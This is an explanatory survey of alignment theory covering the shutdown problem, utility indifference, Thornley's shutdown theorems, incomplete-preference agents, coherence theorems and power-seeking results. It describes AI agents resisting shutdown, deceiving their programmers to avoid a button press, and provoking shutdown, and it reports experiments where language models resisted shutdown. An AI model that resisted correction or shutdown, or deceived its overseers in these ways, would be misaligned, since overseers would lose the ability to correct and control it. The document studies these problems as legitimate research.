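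The theorem assumes that the programming language can express these operations briefly, as any ordinary language can. It covers only explanations of behaviour. Someone who could also examine the person's brain would have more evidence, but would still need to decide which parts of the brain count as preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers must add normative assumptions, such as that people are roughly rational in certain situations or that regret is a sign of a mistake.

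This theorem comes closer than the Löbian obstacle to being a barrier result, because it shows that no method that uses only behaviour and simplicity can answer a question that people were trying to answer. It also shows that a successful method needs further assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues added such assumptions when they trained neural networks to learn how a simulated person plans. In one version they knew the true reward for some tasks, and in another they assumed that the person was close to optimal. But most researchers in the area had already assumed that people are approximately rational, so the theorem did more to explain why they needed an assumption than to change their methods.

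### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University models alignment as a communication problem in which N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. The agents succeed if, with high probability, their estimates for every objective end up within ε of one another. Aaronson showed in 2004 that two agents with the same prior beliefs can reach such agreement in a number of messages that does not depend on how much each of them knows. Nayebi allows many agents, many objectives and different prior beliefs.

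He proves that in the worst case, the agents must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however rational they are and whatever procedure they follow. He also gives procedures that do reach agreement, but they need more resources as the number of objectives, agents and possible states of each task grows. The theorem therefore sets a lower bound on communication but does not show that agreement is impossible.

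The bound is low for modest numbers of agents and objectives. With two agents, a thousand objectives and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. It becomes impractically large only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values will fail and that people should agree on a smaller set of objectives. This follows only if "all human values" amounts to an enormous number of separate objectives in his model's sense, which is a claim about people that the proof does not establish. Agreement also does not guarantee safety, since agents can agree on a mistaken estimate, and an AI system that deceives people would not follow his procedures at all.

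The bound covers every procedure, so nobody can escape it by inventing a cleverer one, the way Shamir and others got past the relativisation barrier with methods that do not relativise. Researchers can only change the problem, for instance by reducing M, as Nayebi did in his next alignment paper, also from 2025, which proposed a short fixed list of safety values for AI systems that accept being switched off.

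## The shutdown problem and its rival solutions

The shutdown problem is the closest thing agent foundations has to a shared research target. Researchers want to specify an agent that lets people switch it off, neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, and is otherwise useful. This is hard because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, whatever the goal is. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off.

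*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) stated the shutdown problem formally. Philosophers and machine learning researchers outside MIRI have since proposed competing solutions.

### Five desiderata

An agent is corrigible, in the paper's terms, if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it. Switching an agent off is the crudest kind of correction, so Soares and colleagues used it as a small model of the rest. They did not expect anyone to fit real systems with a button on the basis of their work. Their agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and they wanted a function with five properties:

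1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises its normal utility function.

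In the model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers press the button, then acts again. Its normal utility function, N, is the programmers' first attempt to state what they want and may be wrong. A second function, S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine N and S into one function U.

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 4, and the programmers are equally likely to press or not. The agent then expects 7. If it can deceive the programmers into never pressing, which lowers its utility by 1, it gets 9, so it deceives them. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent expects 15, but it can get 20 by behaving so badly that the programmers are certain to press. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If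 it wins a lottery, for example, normal operation becomes worth more than shutdown.

### Utility indifference and where it fails

Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, adjusts the value of shutdown to match whatever the agent has done. Soares and colleagues studied a version in which, after a first action a:

- U = N if nobody presses the button
- U = S + f(a) if somebody does, where f(a) = E[N | unpressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

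Here E[N | unpressed, a] is the value of N that the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. The correction f(a) equals the value the agent would have expected without the press minus the value it expects from shutting down.

With the earlier numbers, honest work is worth 10 without a press and 4 with one, so the correction is 6 and the total is 10 either way. Deception is worth 9 without a press and 4 with one, so the correction is 5 and the total is 9 either way. The agent therefore works honestly, however much deception would change the chance of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, the correction no longer depends on what the agent does, so the agent maximises S and shuts down, as the first desideratum requires.

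In general, the expected value of U for any first action equals the expected value of N if nobody presses the button. This equality removes the incentive to deceive, but it also causes the failures.

Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button lowers N by 0.1. With the safe software, N is 9.9 and S is 0, so the correction is 9.9 and the total is 9.9. With the unsafe software, N is 10 and S is −1,000, because the machines would keep running after a shutdown, so the correction is 1,010 and the total is 10. The agent chooses the unsafe software, and would do so however small the gain in N or terrible the result, so the formula fails the fourth desideratum.

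A coin toss shows how it fails the third desideratum. Suppose N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, the expected value of N is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It acts as though arranging to be switched off after bad news would prevent the bad news. If someone has already installed an arm that presses the button after heads, the agent removes it, which violates the second desideratum. Even the fifth holds only in an odd sense, since the agent behaves like one that maximises N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

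Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of "what would happen if" might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about solving the problem of successors, because the utility adjustment that makes the agent indifferent to shutdown also offsets the loss of its ability to shut down. They suspected that no simple combination of N and S could meet all five desiderata, but they did not have a proof, which would have been a barrier result.

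They also doubted their own list. The fourth desideratum conflicts with the fifth unless someone decides how much effort an agent should devote to keeping its successors obedient, and an agent with no limit would waste its resources on repeated checks. It is also unclear what shutting down means for a system halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby. *Utility indifference*, a page on the alignment research reference site Arbital, makes preserving the switch part of the term's definition, so the 2015 formula does not achieve utility indifference by that definition.

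### Yudkowsky's case that the failure was progress

Yudkowsky used this episode to explain what progress in AI safety looks like, in comments that he wrote before the 2016 review and that Soares later published with his own. At first, he wrote, people joke that an AI should have an off switch but that holding the switch might be dangerous. Then they realise that utility indifference is an open problem. Later they solve it for agents with unlimited computing power, and much later they find a version that works with real machine learning.

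Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had noticed that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky still counted it as a large advance in "conceptual clarity", because someone who knew the proposal and its faults would not build the same mistake into a real system. He thought the main benefit came from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open".

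Mathematicians also give credit for good questions and for failures that reveal where a difficulty lies. Later work supports Yudkowsky to some extent, since people with no stake in MIRI's programme read the 2015 paper and designed their proposals to avoid its failures. But his standard is generous, because any failed proposal counts as progress once somebody explains the failure. Researchers could keep making this kind of progress without getting nearer to a safe system. No one has completed the next stage he described, which is a solution that assumes unlimited computing power and that other researchers accept.

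### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues had shown that particular utility functions fail. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks which properties of an agent cause the problem. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. He leaves out the requirement about successors. His theorems cover a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers.

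The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, say from 50 per cent to 20 or 90. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. Most of the theorem's six conditions are standard, for example that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it likes a higher chance of what it prefers. The most debatable condition is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button in itself.

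An agent might avoid the shutdown problem by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent can live a short or a long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts, and for a given length of life it prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that long life, and that long life to a short life with 2. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long life, and at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

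This argument needs completeness, the condition that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

The Third Theorem adds the condition that the agent is patient. A useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose it also doesn't prefer running for an extra day and finding nothing before shutdown to shutting down a day sooner. Then it prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and then shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts today to prevent tomorrow's shutdown. More patient agents would give up more, and agents generally have to be patient to be useful.

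These theorems guide research by showing that any agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. A reader can therefore ask of any proposal which condition the proposed agent would violate. Thornley examined the conditions and found none where violating it would clearly keep an agent both useful and safe. Training an agent to dislike tampering looks promising, but he argued that it might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it met in training. It could still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity.

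Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but disputes what it shows about catastrophic risk. He points out that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something foul may still drop it when told to, because its preferences depend on what its owner has said. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an AI system that cares what people want would not be indifferent to defying them. Thornley argued that it is hard to make a system that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that a system can fall well short of that without being so unconcerned with people that it causes a catastrophe after they have warned it.

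The experiments he reviews do not settle the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Nothing harmful depended on the outcome of Schlatter's test, so it provides little evidence about the catastrophes that Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

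### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness by having agents form preferences only between trajectories, or possible courses of events, of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in lives of the same length, but it would have no preference between any short life and any long one. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because adding a fact to one of the lives would not make the agent prefer it. Philosophers have argued that incomplete preferences expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it worse off.

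In this work, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) address the danger that such an agent might choose at random whether to resist its operators. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, they argue that a system in the real world never chooses between trajectories that are guaranteed to happen, only between lotteries over many trajectories. Thornley has proved that, with some further conditions, his rule about trajectories implies a rule about lotteries called Neutrality+. An agent that follows Neutrality+ adds up how well an option would do at each possible trajectory length, and ignores how likely each length is.

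Suppose an agent will find 5 facts if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late. If it blocks the shutdown button, it finds one fact fewer in either case, but the chance of early shutdown falls from 50 to 10 per cent. An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because it expects 8.5 facts if it does and 7.5 if it doesn't. The neutral agent compares the unweighted totals, 5 + 10 and 4 + 9, and leaves the button alone. This comparison applies only if both options leave the same shutdown times possible, so it does not cover an action that would rule out early shutdown entirely.

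To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues place one in the same small grid many times. It collects coins and may press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths and m is the most it could collect in that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long one in the first two rounds has its third-round reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it switches. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot simply take turns. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally often at random and then collects as much as possible in that length. Simple agents learned to do this with little extra training. *Transactions on Machine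 Learning Research*, a refereed journal, published the work by Thornley and colleagues in 2025.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in the same way and tested them on new grid designs. With two training algorithms, the networks scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. They were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than networks trained only to collect coins, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely. A language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality on written versions of the task.

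A version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on LessWrong describes a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when they would shut down. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. An agent that fully satisfied the theory would never pay, so the theorem about neutral agents does not yet describe these models.

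Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents much less useful. In these experiments, an agent counts as useful if it does well in whatever time it has chosen to have. If pressing the delay button would let an agent collect 100 coins instead of 1, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they avoid that measure because an agent that did well on it would prefer longer lives and might resist shutdown. They also argue that agents that follow Neutrality+ can be useful in the ordinary sense, because such agents behave like a person who works hard but is certain they can't influence when they will die.

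### Other ways to make an agent accept shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI system whose only final goal is to be shut down, dropping the demand that an agent should not seek shutdown. The system does useful work because people make shutdown the reward for it. They argue that developers could train such a system with existing methods, and that it would have no reason to preserve itself or gather power indefinitely. It would also act as a trip wire. If it became capable of escaping its constraints, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert its developers.

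The 2015 paper had warned that an agent like this might deliberately cause harm to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. Thornley and colleagues still consider it a serious objection and add another, that the system might do great damage to prevent anyone from ever turning it back on.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an agent that is uncertain what people want and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that stopping would be best. Thorstad draws on this approach. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on this kind of uncertainty. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether stimulants or opiates satisfy them more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Thornley and colleagues object that the agent must already have the goal of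 satisfying its user, and that giving it this goal is most of the alignment problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even an agent with the same goals as a rational human may avoid shutdown if one of them knows something the other does not. Some obvious remedies, such as giving them more information, can make this worse.

Nayebi's second alignment paper of 2025 addresses that game by replacing the single utility function with five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. He weights them so that a gain on one score outweighs any gain on the scores after it. He proves that an agent built this way is corrigible in a single round of the game. He also proves a limit on the chance of a violation over many rounds, and when the agent builds other agents, provided the agent has learned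 each score with only a small error.

The strict weighting addresses Thornley's worry that a trained dislike of tampering might be too weak, but not his worry that it might be too narrow, because the proof assumes that the agent has accurately learned what deference is. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, once an attacker has modified it, will ever violate corrigibility, though it is possible to check this over a fixed number of steps.

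### Whether these proposals solve the same problem

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) offers another list of desiderata. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which an AI system tries to do what a person wants, and requires the system's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its other preferences. The lists disagree even on whether an agent may bring about its own shutdown.

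| Work | May the agent bring about its own shutdown? | What counts as useful |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | No | Maximising the normal utility function |
| Thornley | No | Pursuing goals competently |
| Cullen and colleagues | It should have no preference about when it shuts down | Collecting as much as possible in the time it has |
| Goldstein and Robinson | Yes, this is its only final goal | Doing work as a means to shutdown |
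| Thorstad | Yes, since this may be desirable if its actions would lead to catastrophe | Pursuing goals competently |
| *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* | Not if the person wants it to keep running | Realising human preferences |

Thornley's statement of the problem omits the requirement about successors, which utility indifference failed most badly, so an agent could satisfy his version and fail the original. Nayebi keeps that requirement and adds truthfulness and low impact. Thorstad considers only situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This makes the problem easier in one way, because the agent is allowed to resist shutdown at other times.

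The Kepler conjecture kept the same statement for the four centuries it took to prove, so everyone knew what Hales had to show. Mathematicians do sometimes revise a statement. Euler's formula says that a flat-faced solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces make 2. This fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and mathematicians eventually restricted the formula to solids without holes. Anyone could confirm that failure by counting, but there is no such count for how competently an agent pursues its goals, and researchers have altered the shutdown problem partly to suit the solutions they had in mind.

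No one's acceptance would close the problem, either. Referees at *Philosophical Studies*, which published both Thornley's theorems and Goldstein and Robinson's proposal, could judge whether each paper deserved publication, but they had no official description like Fefferman's to compare them with. Soares and colleagues are the most natural judges, but they expected the eventual theory of corrigibility to look nothing like their own framework. Many published objections come from people with a rival proposal. Thorstad does not have one, and he and Cullen's group agree about how many coins a neutral agent will collect. They disagree about whether collecting so few is acceptable in exchange for an agent that does not resist shutdown, which none of the theorems settles.

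## Coherence theorems: agreed proofs, disputed meaning

Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem depends on agents with incomplete preferences, but many alignment researchers had long assumed that a very capable agent would not keep such preferences. They reasoned that an agent can lose things it values unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and that a capable agent would avoid such losses by acting this way. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made a version of this coherence argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky later wrote that a large family of theorems supported it.

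The argument appears to predict how future AI systems will behave, whatever their designers intended. An agent that maximises expected utility will usually have a reason to acquire resources and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goals. Nobody in the debate disputes the proofs, but since 2023 alignment researchers have openly disagreed about what the theorems imply.

### From preferences to a utility function

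John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, each of which yields various outcomes with known probabilities. The agent's preferences may meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
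- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

The agent meets all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

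Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qⱼ u(yⱼ)

Here X yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and Y yields outcome yⱼ with probability qⱼ. An agent with even one gap in its preferences therefore has no such function.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show why an agent should meet the theorem's conditions, which the theorem itself does not explain. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with C, it will pay to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, ending up with C again and three pennies less.

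### A loss and a rule that avoids it

Incomplete preferences lead to a less obvious loss. Let A be a Fabergé egg, A− the same egg with a dollar less, and B a wedding album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either egg. It starts with A, and someone offers it two trades in turn.

1. It may swap A for B. It does not prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. It may then swap B for A−. It does not prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

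If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. Philosophers call accepting both a dominated strategy because another available strategy was better in one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley points out that nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to accept both trades. Under a simple rule he proposes, the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will therefore refuse A− and keep the album. It still has no preference between the album and the egg, and adding a dollar to either need not give it one.

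Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would not give up A if everything it could get afterwards were worse than A. Suppose it gives up A and must then choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than A. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than A, so the agent would have kept A.

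The original rule can forbid sensible choices once an agent learns how a gamble turned out. Suppose an agent turns down $40 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of $100, and the ticket loses. If someone now offers $39 for the worthless ticket, the rule forbids the sale because $39 is less than $40. After a commenter on the post raised this kind of case, Thornley limited the rule to situations in which the agent has learned nothing new about the outcomes of its gambles.

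### What the cited theorems cover

Thornley's title refers to theorems stating that any agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He examined the results that alignment researchers had cited and found that none of them states this.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | The four conditions, with probabilities already given | The preferences fit a utility function. |
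| Savage | Conditions on preferences alone | The preferences fit a utility function and a set of probabilities. |
| Dutch book | The agent bets at odds that match its beliefs | The agent avoids a sure loss only if its beliefs obey the laws of probability. |
| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | The beliefs behave like probabilities. |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities. |

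Only the Dutch book and complete class theorems concern avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments constrain what an agent believes, but not what it wants. The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument requires, and a graph shows why it works. Suppose the world may be in one of two states, and plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utility in each state. If the agent can randomise, these points fill a region without dents. An undominated policy lies on the region's outer edge, where one can draw a straight line that just touches the region. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two states, and with these weights as probabilities, the policy maximises expected utility. But an agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility to plot, so the construction doesn't apply to it.

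Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing part of the argument. He would use a money pump to establish transitivity, and if an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a pump. He would then use the complete class theorem to finish the argument. Thornley answered that his rule protects an agent from these swaps, and that the money pump for cyclic preferences rules out only cycles, which is weaker than the transitivity the theorem needs.

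Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that acted incoherently without being dominated. Thornley replied that the comparison was wrong because one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, and indifference is compatible with completeness. He repeated his example of A, A− and B, and said the agent could be as powerful as Yudkowsky liked. Yudkowsky wanted to see what the agent would do in a concrete situation, and the discussion went no further.

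Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected mainly to the title. He said one could equally write a post called "there are no voting impossibility theorems" on the grounds that Arrow's assumptions do not always hold. He is right that a theorem with doubtful assumptions is still a theorem, but that does not save the coherence argument, which was meant to show, among other things, that capable agents have complete preferences.

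Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Thornley about nearly everything except how serious the mistake was. Shah thought an English summary of a theorem could leave out some of its assumptions, and that people had already questioned this one, completeness. Thornley thought omitting it had led researchers to dismiss a promising approach to the shutdown problem. Shah ended by saying they seemed to "agree on the object-level facts".

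### Whether past choices should matter

Philosophers had been arguing about the same step for some time. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions as requirements of rationality. He considers the money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but claims less for continuity. His pumps for the other conditions assume completeness, so his case for expected utility depends heavily on it.

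Gustafsson accepts that an agent facing the egg and the album can refuse the second trade, but he argues that it has already gone wrong by then. On his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Having once held A is therefore irrelevant when the agent chooses between B and A−, and accepting A− is not irrational. But accepting both trades is irrational, and he holds that any irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must be the first trade. He concludes that an agent should keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B, and he uses this requirement to build a longer money pump in which incomplete preferences force the agent to lose.

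The argument is valid, but an opponent can reject the premise that the past is irrelevant. Thornley designed his rule to violate this premise. Gustafsson argues separately against agents that bind themselves to earlier plans, and a reader convinced by those arguments has a reason to think that incomplete preferences are irrational. Predicting what AI systems will do requires a different premise, that capable systems will in fact ignore their past choices. Someone could accept Gustafsson's arguments about rationality and still expect engineers to train a system that follows Thornley's rule.

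A commenter on Thornley's post objected to Gustafsson's requirement itself. If A is an apple, B a banana and B− a slightly worse banana, a person with no preference between apples and bananas has no reason to take the banana now just to avoid a later choice between an apple and the worse banana. The requirement would make sense if the apple and the banana were exactly equal in value, since a small risk would then break the tie, but incomparable goods are not equal in value.

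### Would an agent fill the gaps itself?

John Wentworth once held a view close to Thornley's. In 2019 he described an agent that would not trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and he saw nothing wrong with it. By 2023 Soares had persuaded him otherwise, and Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

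Wentworth had modelled such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose one member wants apples and the other wants bananas. The agent will be offered either three bananas for one apple or three apples for one banana, with equal probability. Whichever offer comes, the member who would lose fruit vetoes it. But if both members agree in advance to accept either offer, each gains one of its favourite fruit on average. The agent then trades as if it wanted as much fruit as possible. It has replaced its incomplete preferences with complete ones, and on average it does better by its original standards.

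This objection concerns gains that an agent misses by refusing trades, not losses to a trader who tricks it out of its egg. An agent following Wentworth's own 2019 rule can miss such gains even without uncertainty, because it trades only for something it strictly prefers. Suppose it has A, does not strictly prefer B to A, and can swap A for B and then B for A+, a slightly better version of A. It refuses the first swap and never gets A+. Read literally, Thornley's rule permits this too, because an agent that keeps A has not previously turned down anything better.

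In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen set out to refute Wentworth and Lorell formally. His agent compares whole plans at the outset, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and sticks to one of the rest. In the A+ example, it discards the plan of keeping A, which is worse than making both swaps. In the egg and album example, it discards the plan that ends in A−. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids foreseeable losses even though its preferences remain incomplete.

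The argument then moved to what "remain incomplete" means. Thornley had accepted that an agent with a sufficiently varied history of choices would have to act as if its preferences were complete, a process participants call trammelling, though this might take a very long time or never happen. Petersen argued that his agent need not undergo trammelling, but a commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that he had changed the word's meaning and that his proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling". The fruit example partly supports this objection. Petersen's agent would discard the plan of refusing both offers and commit to accepting one or both. Whichever plan it kept, its trades would look like those of an agent with complete preferences. If it accepted both offers, it could pass for an agent that values apples and bananas equally. But a plan fixes only the choices it covers,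 and someone using incomplete preferences for shutdown needs to know whether the particular gap between shorter and longer lives will survive. Petersen's theorems address that question under stated conditions, which a trained system might not meet.

### What the preferences are about

In an earlier objection to coherence arguments, Shah (2018) pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score entire histories of the universe. A robot that twitches at random maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Being an expected utility maximiser in this sense therefore doesn't imply wanting power or resisting shutdown. Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the arguments still show a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, because an agent that notices it is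 losing things it cares about has a reason to change.

Whether an agent is losing anything depends on what it cares about. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and may change its behaviour, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it is getting what it wants. Nobody can tell from the theorem which of these the agent cares about, so a prediction about a real AI system needs a further claim about what that system values.

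### Where the exchange stands

In June 2024 a LessWrong user posted *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* The user had looked for a mathematical refutation of Thornley's post, which had more than a hundred comments, and found none. Thornley answered that nobody had disputed his central claim in the year since he made it. He added that training might still produce expected utility maximisers for reasons unrelated to coherence.

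Wentworth thought that some details of Thornley's argument were wrong but accepted "an importantly correct claim close to his". The classic theorems start from lists of properties that a powerful agent might not have, so none of them shows that a powerful agent must be an expected utility maximiser. Proving that would first require a mathematical definition of "powerful agent", and Wentworth thought the best available approach was to define optimisation as pushing the world into a relatively small number of states. He also knew of no theorem about approximately coherent agents, though approximate coherence is the most anyone could expect of a real system.

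Two months later, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) proved a result for a small deterministic world in which the agent's values concern only the state at a fixed final time. This restriction rules out Shah's twitching robot, whose utility function scores the whole history, but it also makes the result much narrower than the general claim.

Thornley changed his mind on a smaller point. In the comments on his post, someone described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but lacks a preference between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A, ending up two pennies poorer than if it had chosen A. Thornley replied that an agent that foresaw these offers would choose A at once. But he added that he had recently become less convinced that we should assume an AI system knows its future trades, and he conceded that there may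 be reason to expect transitive preferences after all. His defence of incomplete preferences relies on the same assumption about foresight, so this concession matters for his main claim too.

The participants learned from each other. Thornley repaired his rule, Petersen replaced it with one that takes the future into account, and Wentworth came to describe the missing theorem in terms Thornley could accept. But they still disagreed about whether capable AI systems will maximise expected utility. One commenter on the 2024 post compared fine-tuned language models to an agent that chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U is the action's expected utility and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Such an agent sometimes picks an action it knows to be worse, and a proof about agents that never do this does not show how closely a real system will resemble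 them.

### Power-seeking and optimal policies

Alignment researchers have also argued that an AI system will seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with almost any goal. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest total reward, with later rewards usually discounted.

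Their theorems describe what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions in the same environment. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and go to any of three others. It stays in its final state forever and cares mainly about the long run. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The "off" state gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18, so the optimal policy keeps the agent on for three quarters of these reward functions.

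Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if the options that remain after one action include a copy of those that remain after another, with the states relabelled, then optimal policies tend to favour the action that leaves more options. "Tend to" means that this holds for at least half of the reward functions one gets by rearranging the rewards among the states. They define the power of a state s as

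POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent can expect starting from s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over reward functions. A state has high power if an agent could do well from there with many different goals.

Anyone can check the count of 18 out of 24, but its implications for an AI system depend on how one describes the world. If the description distinguishes ten "off" states and still has three "on" states, the highest reward goes to an "off" state in ten out of thirteen cases. Developers also do not choose reward functions by rearranging rewards at random. Most importantly, a trained policy is rarely optimal, and the agent may not be pursuing the reward at all.

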